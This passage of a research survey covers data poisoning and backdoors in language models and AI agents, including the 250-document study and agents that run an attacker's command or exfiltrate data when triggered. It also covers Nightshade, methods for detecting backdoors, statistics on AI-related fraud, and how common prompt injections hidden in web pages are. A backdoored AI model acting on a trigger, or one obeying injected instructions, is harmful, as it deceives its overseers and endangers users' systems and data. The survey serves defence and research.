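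In the best-documented recent case, Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, uploaded hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs to streaming services between 2017 and 2024 and had bots play them billions of times. In April 2023, the bots played the songs about 81 million times through YouTube Music family plans, where Taylor Swift's whole catalogue received 9.3 million plays. WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026) reports that Smith was sentenced to 18 months in October 2026 and must pay back almost $8.1 million.

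Smith paid people in the US and abroad to register the accounts under false names, and used debit cards obtained under false pretences. The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), the original indictment, mentions over a thousand bot accounts, while Tom's Hardware's *American jailed for commanding 10,000 bots to stream his own AI-generated songs* (2026) reports up to 10,000. The higher figure fits the April 2023 total better, since 1,000 accounts would each have had to play a new song every 32 seconds, day and night.

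Smith wanted royalties and did not need to change anyone's recommendations. Streaming services look for sudden jumps in plays, so he spread the bots' listening over thousands of songs. With 200,000 songs, for example, 81 million plays a month would come to about 400 per song. Someone promoting one song has to concentrate the plays on it, which makes the fraud more visible.

The case therefore shows that fake listeners can inflate play counts, but gives little evidence of whether they can influence a system that recommends songs. In a similar case reported by Music Business Worldwide, a Danish court sentenced a man to 18 months in March 2024 for using bots to inflate the plays of 689 tracks.

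### Tay

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot on Twitter that was supposed to learn from its conversations. Users coordinated to feed it racist and abusive material, and it soon posted similar messages. Microsoft shut it down in less than a day and apologised.

Some of the worst posts by Microsoft's chatbot Tay came from a badly designed feature that repeated whatever a user told it to say. The bot need not have learned anything to produce them, although people often cite Tay as the classic case of data poisoning. Microsoft published few technical details, so outsiders can't tell how much of the other posts came from learning. Whether Tay repeated users' words or learned from them, nothing checked those words before it used them in public.

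### Defences for systems that keep learning

The simplest defence is to limit how much any one account can influence the system. Bursztein recommends capping the number of training examples per user, or giving each additional example from the same user less weight. If each account may contribute only one value a week to the anomaly detector, an attacker who wants to supply 40% of a week's data needs a separate account for each value. The operator then has to make accounts expensive to create, for example by requiring a phone number or a payment card. This raises the cost of an attack but doesn't stop an attacker with enough money, as Smith had.

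Fake accounts that promote the same item have to behave alike in at least one respect, which detectors can look for. In *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders*, Shams and Leith (2023) look at the item instead of the accounts. Matrix factorisation recommenders describe each item by a list of numbers learned from its ratings, and their method looks for suspicious shifts in that list. *SemanticShield* uses a language model to audit suspicious profiles. Monitoring a recommender's overall accuracy doesn't help much, since even the strongest attack in Lam and Riedl's tests increased the average prediction error by only 0.023 of a star.

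Attackers can use fake feedback to harm a target directly, as when users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings in 2017 to push down CNN's app. A platform that automatically penalises anyone with fake engagement gives attackers another way to harm their targets. Bursztein has seen attackers buy fake likes for innocent people's content, either to hide their own manipulation or to get those people punished.

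Delayed retraining gives the operator time to find false data before the system learns from it. The operator can hold back a week's data, remove data from accounts it has since closed, and train on the rest. Tay had no such delay. The drawback of waiting is that the system also reacts a week late to genuine changes, such as a new type of spam.

Kloft and Laskov suggest that the operator switch learning off and return to an earlier safe version when false alarms exceed a set limit, because the detector flags more honest data as poisoning moves its mean. With the limit at 1%, an attacker who supplies 10% of the data can move the mean by at most 0.37 on average, according to their formula, which accounts for the honest values that the detector drops. An attacker could also trigger this safeguard on purpose to stop the detector from adapting.

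Finally, the operator can check the system against data that attackers can't touch. Bursztein recommends requiring a new model to correctly classify a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal content before it goes live, and comparing the old and new models on the same traffic. For new items, Lam and Riedl suggest starting with ratings from professional critics or trusted volunteers. If a new product has ten trusted ratings averaging three stars, six fake five-star ratings raise its average to 3.75, whereas without the trusted ratings its average would be five.

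Nelson and colleagues tried checking each message before the filter learned from it. They trained small filters with and without the message and rejected it if it made the filter noticeably worse at sorting other mail. In a small test, this caught every dictionary-filled email and flagged none of the 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the focused attack because the test data didn't include the email the attacker wanted to block, which hadn't arrived yet. A backdoor can also pass this kind of check, because only the attacker knows its trigger and the test data is unlikely to contain it.

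## Poisoned documents in the training data of language models

Most of a large language model's training data comes from strangers, so its developer can't close suspicious accounts or cap how much each one contributes, as the operator of a spam filter can. Pretraining, the first stage, uses an enormous collection of web pages, and anyone who gets text onto those pages may add to it. Developers choose the smaller sets of examples for the second stage, post-training, more carefully, so outsiders mostly have to target the pretraining data.

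### From a web page to a training set

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Software extracts the text from each page and drops menus and other clutter. Filters then remove pages that are too short, repetitive, badly written or in the wrong language. This process removes most pages, so an attacker who publishes a poisoned page can't be sure that any model will train on it.

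Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments left on other people's websites:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a recent crawl. To measure the other two steps, they replaced the comments in stored copies of these pages with their own text and ran the copies through the tools behind an open training set. The extraction software kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters. Together, these rates imply that about 0.13% of crawled pages would reach the training set with their comments included. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in the same training set.

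If 0.13% of attempts succeed, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the training data has to try about 190,000 pages. An attacker who skips pages without a comment box might need only about 6,300 comments, since about 4% of comments on the remaining pages get through. However, the researchers posted nothing on live sites, many of which block automated comments. Their comments also averaged only 38 words, far shorter than the documents in most backdoor experiments. They found that advertisements can't get poisoned text into the data, because the crawler's stored text doesn't include them.

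### Expired domains and timed edits

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two more reliable ways to poison training data. The first targets collections of captioned pictures used to train image models. Because of copyright and storage costs, publishers of these collections distribute a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the domain names later expire, and anyone can then buy one and put a different picture at the old address, while the caption on the list stays the same.

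At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the roughly 400 million pictures in LAION-400M, or some 40,000 pictures, for $60 a year by buying expired domains. Carlini and colleagues bought a few expired domains for each of ten such datasets and served only error messages from them. Over six months, they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

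In a lab test, replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the training set, made the trained model put a chosen image in the wrong category 60% of the time. The researchers also looked for real cases of this attack but found none. The only domain they found with a new owner and altered pictures was serving adverts.

The second method uses Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but training sets use snapshots of the encyclopedia, and the software that made the snapshots copied articles in a predictable order. An attacker could time an edit to be copied before anyone undid it, and the edit could then stay in the snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way, and a median of 8.2% across other languages, although they accept that Wikipedia's limits on editing would prevent an attack on that scale.

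### Making a model worse, or changing one answer

An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has to compete with all the clean data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on data with different shares of poison, ε, and measured how much worse each one predicted clean text. The loss of quality Δ roughly followed

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

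where C and a depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained. Since the damage depends on the share, an attacker needs about ten times as much poison to reach the same share of a dataset ten times as large. With trillions of words in the data, this is close to hopeless for an outsider.

Changing the answer on one subject is easier, because the poison competes mainly with other documents on that subject. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with 2,000 articles containing false claims about vaccines. A language model wrote the articles for about $5. The poisoned model produced 4.8% more harmful medical content than a clean one and did just as well on standard tests. The researchers put the articles directly into the training data, so the $5 doesn't cover getting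 them there, which is the hard part of a real attack.

Graf and colleagues measured how much of such a bias remains after post-training. They trained small models on data in which 0.1% of the text was poisoned to favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Before post-training, their largest model (1.3 billion parameters) preferred the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Clean post-training reduced the gap to 2.6 points. In the smallest model, the gap fell only from 18.6 points to 7.4. The greater reduction in the largest model is mildly reassuring about large chatbots, though even that model is tiny by current standards.

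### The 250-document experiment

Until 2025, researchers generally assumed that planting a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a trigger activates, required poisoning a fixed percentage of the training data. This made large models look safer, because they usually train on more data and an attacker would need more poisoned documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption.

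The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes and trained each configuration three times, for 72 models in all.

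The researchers chose a harmless behaviour to plant. Each poisoned document began with a passage of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then a few hundred random tokens. A model that learned this pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The researchers measured the effect using perplexity, a number that rises as text becomes harder to predict. An increase of 50 meant the output was visibly broken.

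One hundred poisoned documents did not reliably work on any model. With 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, though the smallest model reacted later and more weakly than the others. With 500, the results for the four sizes were hard to tell apart. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's.

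Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other settings. An existing 6.9-billion-parameter model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, not their share of the data. They also poisoned a chatbot's post-training so that it answered harmful requests followed by a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

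### Why the number hardly grows

The earlier anomaly detector resisted a small minority because honest values kept pulling its average back. A rare trigger meets no such resistance. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model learns what follows a phrase by counting:

P(gibberish after the phrase) = poisoned documents / (poisoned documents + clean documents containing the phrase)

If an attacker adds 250 poisoned documents containing a phrase that never occurs in clean text, every document with that phrase is poisoned, whether there are a million clean documents or a billion. If the phrase appears in one clean document in 100,000, then 10 of a million clean documents contain it, so 250 of the 260 documents with the phrase, or 96%, are poisoned. With a billion clean documents, 10,000 contain the phrase, and the poisoned share drops to 2.4%.

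Real models don't learn by simple counting. They need a number of examples before they pick up a rule, which is presumably why 100 documents failed. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs some number of separate training steps on poisoned text, which would explain why the attack took more examples when many were packed into the same step. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution by the extra clean text.

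### What survives later training

The gibberish experiment did not show whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for much larger models, whether the same is true of more complicated behaviour, or whether the backdoor survives post-training. Anthropic added in its account of the study that an attacker's main difficulty had always been getting any document into the training data, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make that page longer.

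Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether the effects of poisoning survive post-training. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion parameters, then post-trained the models on clean data. A backdoor that made the models output gibberish survived, as did one that made them reveal their instructions, but one that made them answer harmful requests did not.

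Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned pretraining data to make agents run a planted command. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The planted command fetches a program from the attacker's server and runs it, so the attacker can change what the program does long after the model's release.

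They compared two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was an everyday one, a file path containing a certain company's name, which an employee of that company could set off just by asking for help with a file. The table shows how much of the planted behaviour remained after clean post-training. For the commands, the last column gives the share of requests on which the agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries.

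| Study | Planted behaviour | Share of data poisoned | After clean post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 0.001% | Survived |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answering harmful requests after a trigger | 0.1% | Did not survive |
| Hu and colleagues | Command, everyday trigger, 4B model | 0.1% | 92.7% |
| Hu and colleagues | Command, rare trigger, 4B model | 0.1% | 10.5% |
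| Hu and colleagues | Command, rare trigger, 4B model | 0.0005% | 1.4% |

The 92.7% result took about half a million poisoned documents, an estimate based on the 2,500 documents in the 0.0005% dose, so the figure of 250 does not apply to this behaviour. The 1.4% result comes from a single training run and counts any success in 32 tries, so the rate per try may be much lower. But an attacker gets many tries if an agent encounters the trigger every day.

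The success of the everyday trigger does not fit well with the counting argument, which favours rare triggers. Perhaps such paths are scarce enough in ordinary web text that few clean documents contradicted the poison. The phrasing of the poison also mattered. Documents that imitated a conversation with an agent, as in earlier studies, reached only 3.2% with the everyday trigger. The 92.7% came from ordinary-looking notes and manuals that stated the rule as a fact.

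Success also rose with the size of the model, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. Graf and colleagues saw the opposite with company preferences. One plausible reason is that post-training gives a model plenty of practice at balanced answers but none at handling a trigger its developers don't know about. It is unknown whether the trend continues in models hundreds of times larger, and testing this would be very expensive.

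*SilentCall* (2026) reports that the number of poisoned examples again mattered most for attackers who can access the post-training data or who publish their own altered version of an open model. Its poisoned agents replied normally to the user but also sent data out through an extra tool call whenever the system date was in 2026. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agents did this even without the date trigger, which would make the backdoor easier to notice.

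### The Pravda network

The best-known claim of real-world poisoning concerns Russian propaganda. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of their responses, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes the network as about 150 websites that copy material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The AI Incident Database repeats an estimate that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024.

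Few people seem to read the articles. One of the sites, which The Decoder showed, had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, concluded that the articles were probably meant for chatbots, a tactic now called "LLM grooming".

*LLMs grooming or data voids*, published later in 2025 in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, is the main reply. Its researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions based on the network's claims, putting each question to each chatbot four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. A Pravda site was cited in 34 answers (8%), but most of these treated the claim as unverified or false, and only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

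All 34 citations came from narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered, and questions about widely debunked claims produced none. The researchers therefore blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources are so scarce that a search returns whatever exists. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. In a smaller retest published by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of NewsGuard's false stories and linked to fact-checks, though the article calls the test anecdotal.

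The 5% figure is a more credible guide than the 33% figure to what an ordinary user would see, but neither is a good estimate because both teams chose questions with false claims in mind. Thirteen questions is also a very small sample.

The narrow questions are weaker evidence about the cause than the reply suggests, because poison in the training data would also work best on subjects that few other documents cover, as the counting formula implies. The links are better evidence, because a chatbot that cites a current web page has normally found it through live search. The page is then an input, like the planted texts that agents read, and deleting it would stop the problem. NewsGuard's false stories also ran up to February 2025, a month before its report, so the newest were probably too recent to be in the chatbots' training data.

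NewsGuard's own wording also suggests that the material reaches chatbots through retrieval rather than training. The passage Meduza quotes says that the network infiltrates chatbots' "retrieved data", and Sadeghi, who co-wrote the audit, now defines grooming as getting material into what AI systems "retrieve and synthesize". A direct test would be to ask the same model the same questions with search switched off.

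Both explanations can be partly right, as Lawfare argues. A propagandist can fill a data void on purpose, or create one by inventing a story that nobody else has reason to write about. None of this shows that the articles have changed any model's parameters. Millions of them are online, so some have probably entered training sets, but nobody has measured the effect.

### Artists who poison their own pictures

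Some people poison data to protect their work. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a publisher could plant a backdoor that makes a chatbot produce gibberish when it reads a trigger, then put the trigger on its own pages so that any chatbot with the backdoor that fetched them would malfunction. Nightshade, a tool that computer scientists at the University of Chicago released in January 2024, already lets artists poison their pictures before posting them online.

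The software makes small changes to a picture's pixels, much like those that fool a classifier. A picture of a dog still looks like a dog to people and still has the caption "dog", but to an image model its features resemble those of a cat. A model that trains on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when someone asks for dogs. In *Nightshade* (2024), Shan and colleagues reported that fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt the output for a prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a leading image generator at the time, and that the damage spread to prompts with related words. So few are enough because only a small part of a training set shows any one subject, even when the set contains billions of pictures.

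Nightshade can't affect pictures that a company has already collected. *LightShed* (2025) also describes a detector that recognised nearly all Nightshade pictures in tests and could remove much of the alteration. There is little public evidence that Nightshade has damaged a commercial image generator. Nightshade's creators mainly hoped to make scraping without permission more expensive, so that paying artists for a licence becomes the better deal. Having to clean the pictures does add some expense. If the poison works, the model's users also get worse pictures, although they had no part in the dispute.

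### Filtering and keeping records of the data

Filtering is difficult because an attack needs a near-constant number of poisoned documents. If a filter catches 99% of them, an attacker who gets 25,000 documents as far as the filter still has 250 left. Crude poison is easy to recognise. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training, and Graf and colleagues found that this removed the signal of gibberish attacks, but about two thirds of the false or biased claims they tested kept their meaning. The prose documents that Hu and colleagues used would be even harder to filter, since nothing in their format marks them as poisoned.

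Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the rest of a page, giving less weight to sites where anyone can post anonymously, and comparing copies of the same page over time to see what strangers have added. These checks rely on where the text came from, which is harder for an attacker to disguise than how it reads. They would also throw out a lot of useful writing by honest people.

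The publisher of a dataset can defend against attackers who buy expired domains by listing a cryptographic hash for each picture. A hash is a short code computed from the file, and it changes if the file changes. Six of the datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied adopted such hashes. But websites often resize or compress pictures for innocent reasons, which also changes the hash. Of 2.9 million pictures from one older dataset that were still online, only 1.1 million matched the originals. Hashes also detect only changes made after they were listed, so they don't help if a file was poisoned from the start.

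For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%.

### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

Ordinary tests don't reveal a backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean one scored 58.3%. A tester would have to guess the trigger, and there are too many possible phrases to try.

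Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that narrows the search for a backdoor's trigger. Models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored ones tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gives the model only the special markers that normally open a chat turn, which often makes it reproduce fragments of those examples, including the trigger. It then tests phrases from these fragments for signs of a trigger, such as the model concentrating on the phrase and largely ignoring the rest of the prompt, or its output becoming much less varied. The scanner doesn't need to find the exact wording, because incomplete versions of a trigger often work too.

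A scanner for planted behaviour in language models found 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted response and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). It does less well when the planted behaviour varies, as it does when a model writes insecure code. It also needs the model's parameters, so a company that rents a model through an online service can't run it.

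*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports another method, which analyzes the model's parameters without running the model. It picked out part of the trigger in 14 of 14 backdoored small models. When an attacker who knew about the method hid the backdoor in parts of the model that the calculation doesn't cover, the method found the trigger in none of 16 models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a case where the top suggestions were phrases similar to the real trigger. None of them set off the backdoor, but a person reading them would still know where to look.

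Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably remove backdoors. Anthropic showed in 2024 that planted behaviour could persist through several kinds of safety training. Methods designed to remove backdoors have done better in some tests, without knowledge of the trigger. Detectors that read a model's internal activity have recognised almost perfectly when experimental models were misbehaving, even when the people who built the detectors didn't know the trigger.

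For agents, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check each command before it runs. Software that refuses to download and run programs from unknown servers would stop their attack whatever the trigger. It would not stop a backdoor that makes a coding agent write software with a subtle flaw, because the agent would run only commands it is supposed to run.

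## How common each kind of attack is

Nobody counts all the attacks that exploit AI systems. Every published figure comes from somebody who saw only part of the problem, such as a fraud victim, an AI company or a researcher with a copy of the web. Two figures for the same crime can differ by a factor of 200, as they do for phishing, even when both are reported honestly.

### Who can see what

Police complaints count harm that victims noticed and reported. They are the best source on money lost, but a poor guide to how often criminals use AI, because victims don't see what software wrote the messages they receive. They also don't measure data poisoning, whose victims may never learn about it.

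AI providers see attackers' requests but usually not the results. Their ban counts also rise when they search harder for misuse. Guru and colleagues had enough information to classify 832 accounts, and about 80% of those had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Someone who asks a chatbot for three fake bank letters leaves much less evidence to classify, so the sample probably underrepresents ordinary fraudsters.

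Email security companies scan billions of messages, but they have to guess from each message whether a person or a model wrote it, and they can't count the phishing their filters miss. Web scans are easier to check because other researchers can repeat them on the same public archive. However, these scans don't cover private mailboxes or anything behind a login, which is where many AI assistants work.

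Incident databases mostly collect press reports, so they include attacks that journalists found interesting, such as a deepfake of a president, and leave out ones like a fake bank letter sent to a pensioner. Surveys reach organisations that would never talk to a journalist, but the answers depend on what each organisation's investigators could work out, and the company that publishes the survey often sells security products.

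### 22,364 complaints that mention AI

The best public count of victims is in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion. The FBI labelled 22,364 of them (2.2%) "AI Related", with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the total). It did not use the label in the two previous years, so these figures can't show a trend.

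The label means only that the complaint mentions AI. A complaint about a fake platform that advertised "AI trading" would get the label even if the criminals never used an AI model. A complaint about a scam email written by a chatbot would get it only if the victim suspected a chatbot and said so.

| Crime type | All complaints | Complaints that mention AI | Share of complaints | Share of losses |
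|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Malware | 893 | 42 | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| Employment fraud | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | 16 | 0.4% | 0% |

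These shares are approximate because the crime types in the FBI's breakdown account for only 13,496 of the 22,364 AI complaints and about three quarters of all complaints.

Investment fraud makes up 71% of the losses in complaints that mention AI. It also explains why these complaints have a higher average loss, at about $39,900 compared with $20,700 for all complaints. Excluding investment fraud, the averages are about $14,500 for complaints that mention AI and $13,100 for all complaints. So AI is associated with investment fraud, but there is little sign here that it makes other frauds much more costly.

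According to the FBI, investment complaints mentioning AI account for $632 million, while all investment complaints account for more than $8 billion. The FBI says this gap demonstrates that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. The gap doesn't demonstrate that, because it could also exist if most investment fraudsters didn't use AI.

The evidence that victims overlook AI is stronger. Only 58 malware and ransomware complaints mentioned it, although most of the accounts in Anthropic's sample had used Claude to develop malware. A company hit by ransomware has no way to tell whether a person or an AI wrote it. Age may also affect whether victims notice AI. Complainants aged 17 or under mentioned it in 2.7% of their complaints and those over 60 in 1.6%, though the two groups also report different crimes.

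Phishing complaints from people over 60 rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 23,252 in 2024 and 48,064 in 2025. The eightfold jump in 2024 looks at least partly like a change in how people report or how the FBI sorts the reports, and extortion complaints from the same age group fell by more than a quarter in 2025. The rise in phishing complaints is therefore weak evidence that chatbots have made these attacks more common.

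### How 0.4% and 86% can both be reported

Security vendors have claimed that 83% to 86% of phishing involves AI, but 0.4% of phishing complaints in the FBI's data mention it. If the vendors were right and the complaints were typical of phishing in general, about one in 200 victims of AI phishing would have noticed the AI. That is believable, because a fluent email doesn't show whether a person or an AI wrote it.

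However, "involves AI" can mean that a model wrote the whole email, or only that it translated one sentence, drew the logo or helped program the fake login page. A large part of legitimate office email also involves AI by that standard.

The reported share of phishing that is AI-written also depends on whether a vendor counts emails or campaigns. Suppose nine phishers each send 10,000 emails they wrote themselves, and a tenth sends a million copies of one AI-written email. AI then accounts for 92% of the emails but 10% of the campaigns.

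Finally, vendors sell defences against AI phishing, which gives them a reason to prefer the broad definition and the larger count, though this doesn't make their numbers false.

I would not use either number as the share of phishing that AI writes. The FBI's figure isn't even a strict minimum, because some complaints that mention AI are about frauds that only advertised AI. According to Mimecast, an email security company, Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches found that the volume of AI-assisted text in malicious emails has doubled. That claim is more modest and easier to believe, but a doubling could take the share from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%.

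### What a takedown did to phishing volume

Microsoft detected about 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first quarter of 2026 and 7.6 billion in the second. These figures cover every kind of phishing, and Microsoft did not separate out emails written by AI. They allow a rough test of how much phishing depends on infrastructure, because Microsoft, Europol and other partners disrupted a large phishing service in early March.

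The service, Tycoon2FA, rents out fake login pages that can get past an ordinary second login step. It was behind an average of 15.1 million messages a month in the second half of 2025. By June 2026 the monthly number had fallen to 1.2 million, which Microsoft describes as a 92% decline since the operation began.

That description overstates the takedown's effect, because the 92% is measured from the 2025 average and the volume was already falling. In January it was 54% lower than in December, which Microsoft thinks may reflect the holidays and its earlier action against RedVDS, a service that many Tycoon2FA customers used to send email. The effect was still very large, with volume falling 86% between February, the last month before the takedown, and June. The monthly falls from March to June were 15%, 22%, 74% and 20%.

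When Tycoon2FA's customers lost the phishing pages and hosting behind their links, they kept whatever chatbots they had been using and could still write convincing emails. For this kind of phishing, the infrastructure was harder to replace than the text, and no single service replaced the pages and hosting at a similar scale.

The lesson may not extend much further. Even at its 2025 level, Tycoon2FA accounted for only about 0.5% of the phishing that Microsoft detected, so its decline explains well under a tenth of the 700 million drop between the two quarters. Phishing that hides behind a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, fell from 11.9 million messages in March to 2.2 million in June, while Tycoon2FA's share of these phishing sites fell from 41% to 12%. If the share of sites is a fair guide to the share of messages, other services' volume fell from about 7 million to 2 million, so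 something besides the takedown probably contributed to the decline.

Business email compromise relies more on text, since the first message often contains no link or attachment. Microsoft counted about 10.7 million such attacks in the first quarter, or 0.13% of all phishing. Losses reported to the FBI for 2025 were $3.05 billion from this fraud, compared with $216 million from phishing and spoofing, so message counts are a poor guide to damage.

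More than 80% of the opening messages were generic lines, such as one asking whether the recipient was at their desk, which people can easily write without a language model. A model could be useful in the conversation that follows, but these counts don't cover that part.

On 1 June, one sender emailed more than 67,000 people at more than 42,000 organisations in under three hours. Some of the emails appeared to come from the recipient's chief executive and asked for a change to salary payments. Microsoft attributes the scale to a script that filled in names and addresses and sent the emails through a commercial email service. Criminals could have done this long before chatbots, but a loose definition of "AI-powered" might well include it.

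Voice phishing on Microsoft Teams, a chat and calling app, grew fastest. By the end of June, weekly attempts had reached nearly ten times their mid-2025 level, though they still numbered only about 10,000. Cheap voice bots could explain the rise, but so could the technique spreading among human callers.

### Incident collections and breach surveys

In an early attempt to collect cases, Nahema Marchal and colleagues analysed about 200 incidents of generative AI misuse reported between January 2023 and March 2024, or around 13 a month (abstract reproduced in Schneier, 2024, *Taxonomy of Generative AI Misuse*). The collection was useful for sorting the methods people used, but it was never a good measure of how common misuse was, and it is now out of date. In 2025 the FBI received more than 1,800 complaints a month that mentioned AI.

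In newer breach data from Verizon, phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted methods identified for first getting into a network, according to Mimecast's summary. TechTarget reports that less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions in Verizon's data involved uncommon techniques, so attackers were mostly using AI to speed up familiar ones.

This agrees with Anthropic's findings but doesn't independently confirm them. Verizon worked with Anthropic on the analysis, and its report includes some of the results from the 832 banned accounts.

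IBM's annual study of data breaches gives much larger shares. *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) reports that the one-in-four share was up 56% from the previous year, which implies an earlier share of about 16%. Most of these attacks used deepfake impersonation or AI-enabled malware.

The British version of the announcement, IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026), instead reports that more than one in four organisations worldwide experienced AI-generated attacks. That is different from a quarter of malicious breaches being AI-generated. If 1,000 organisations had one breach each and half of the breaches were malicious, a quarter of the malicious breaches would be 125, or one organisation in eight.

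IBM also found that AI-enabled breaches cost an average of $6 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. The overall average includes accidents as well as attacks, so the difference doesn't show that AI made breaches more expensive. A fairer comparison would be with malicious breaches in which the attacker did not use AI.

More than 20% of organisations in the study reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. Of the figures in these surveys, this comes closest to counting attacks on AI systems themselves, but it is too broad to measure prompt injection or data poisoning. For example, it would also include a breach in which an intruder stole the password to a company's chatbot. The study covers only organisations that had a breach, so the 20% doesn't apply to companies in general.

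### Hidden instructions on the open web

Prompt injection has the best prevalence data of any attack on the models themselves. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched pages at 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then checked the matches. More than half of the 27,860 candidates were false alarms, such as articles about prompt injection.

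That left 12,075 real injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Searches of two other databases of internet servers brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. Nearly 90% of the injections were invisible to people, mostly because they were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display.

The purpose of the injected instructions matters more than the total number of injections. An injection can have more than one purpose, so the rows in this table overlap.

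| Apparent purpose | Injections | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Spoil or disrupt the AI's output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

In the Common Crawl data, website operators placed about 80% of the injections themselves. Khodayari and colleagues see a conflict between people who publish material and companies that collect it automatically. Most of the disruptive instructions are to produce nonsense, which is a nuisance to companies scraping the site but isn't theft. The website figures also depend heavily on copying. A single template accounts for 1,018 of the 2,042 websites, which suggests that one operator or one piece of software produced those 1,018.

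An assistant that opened 1,000 random pages a day from this sample would come across an injection of any kind about every four months, and one that tried to steal data less than once in 300 years. Even then it might not obey, since the models that Khodayari and colleagues tested followed the instructions in under 2% of trials. These rates assume random browsing, but attackers can plant instructions where a particular agent is sure to look, as the researchers who attacked coding agents on GitHub did.

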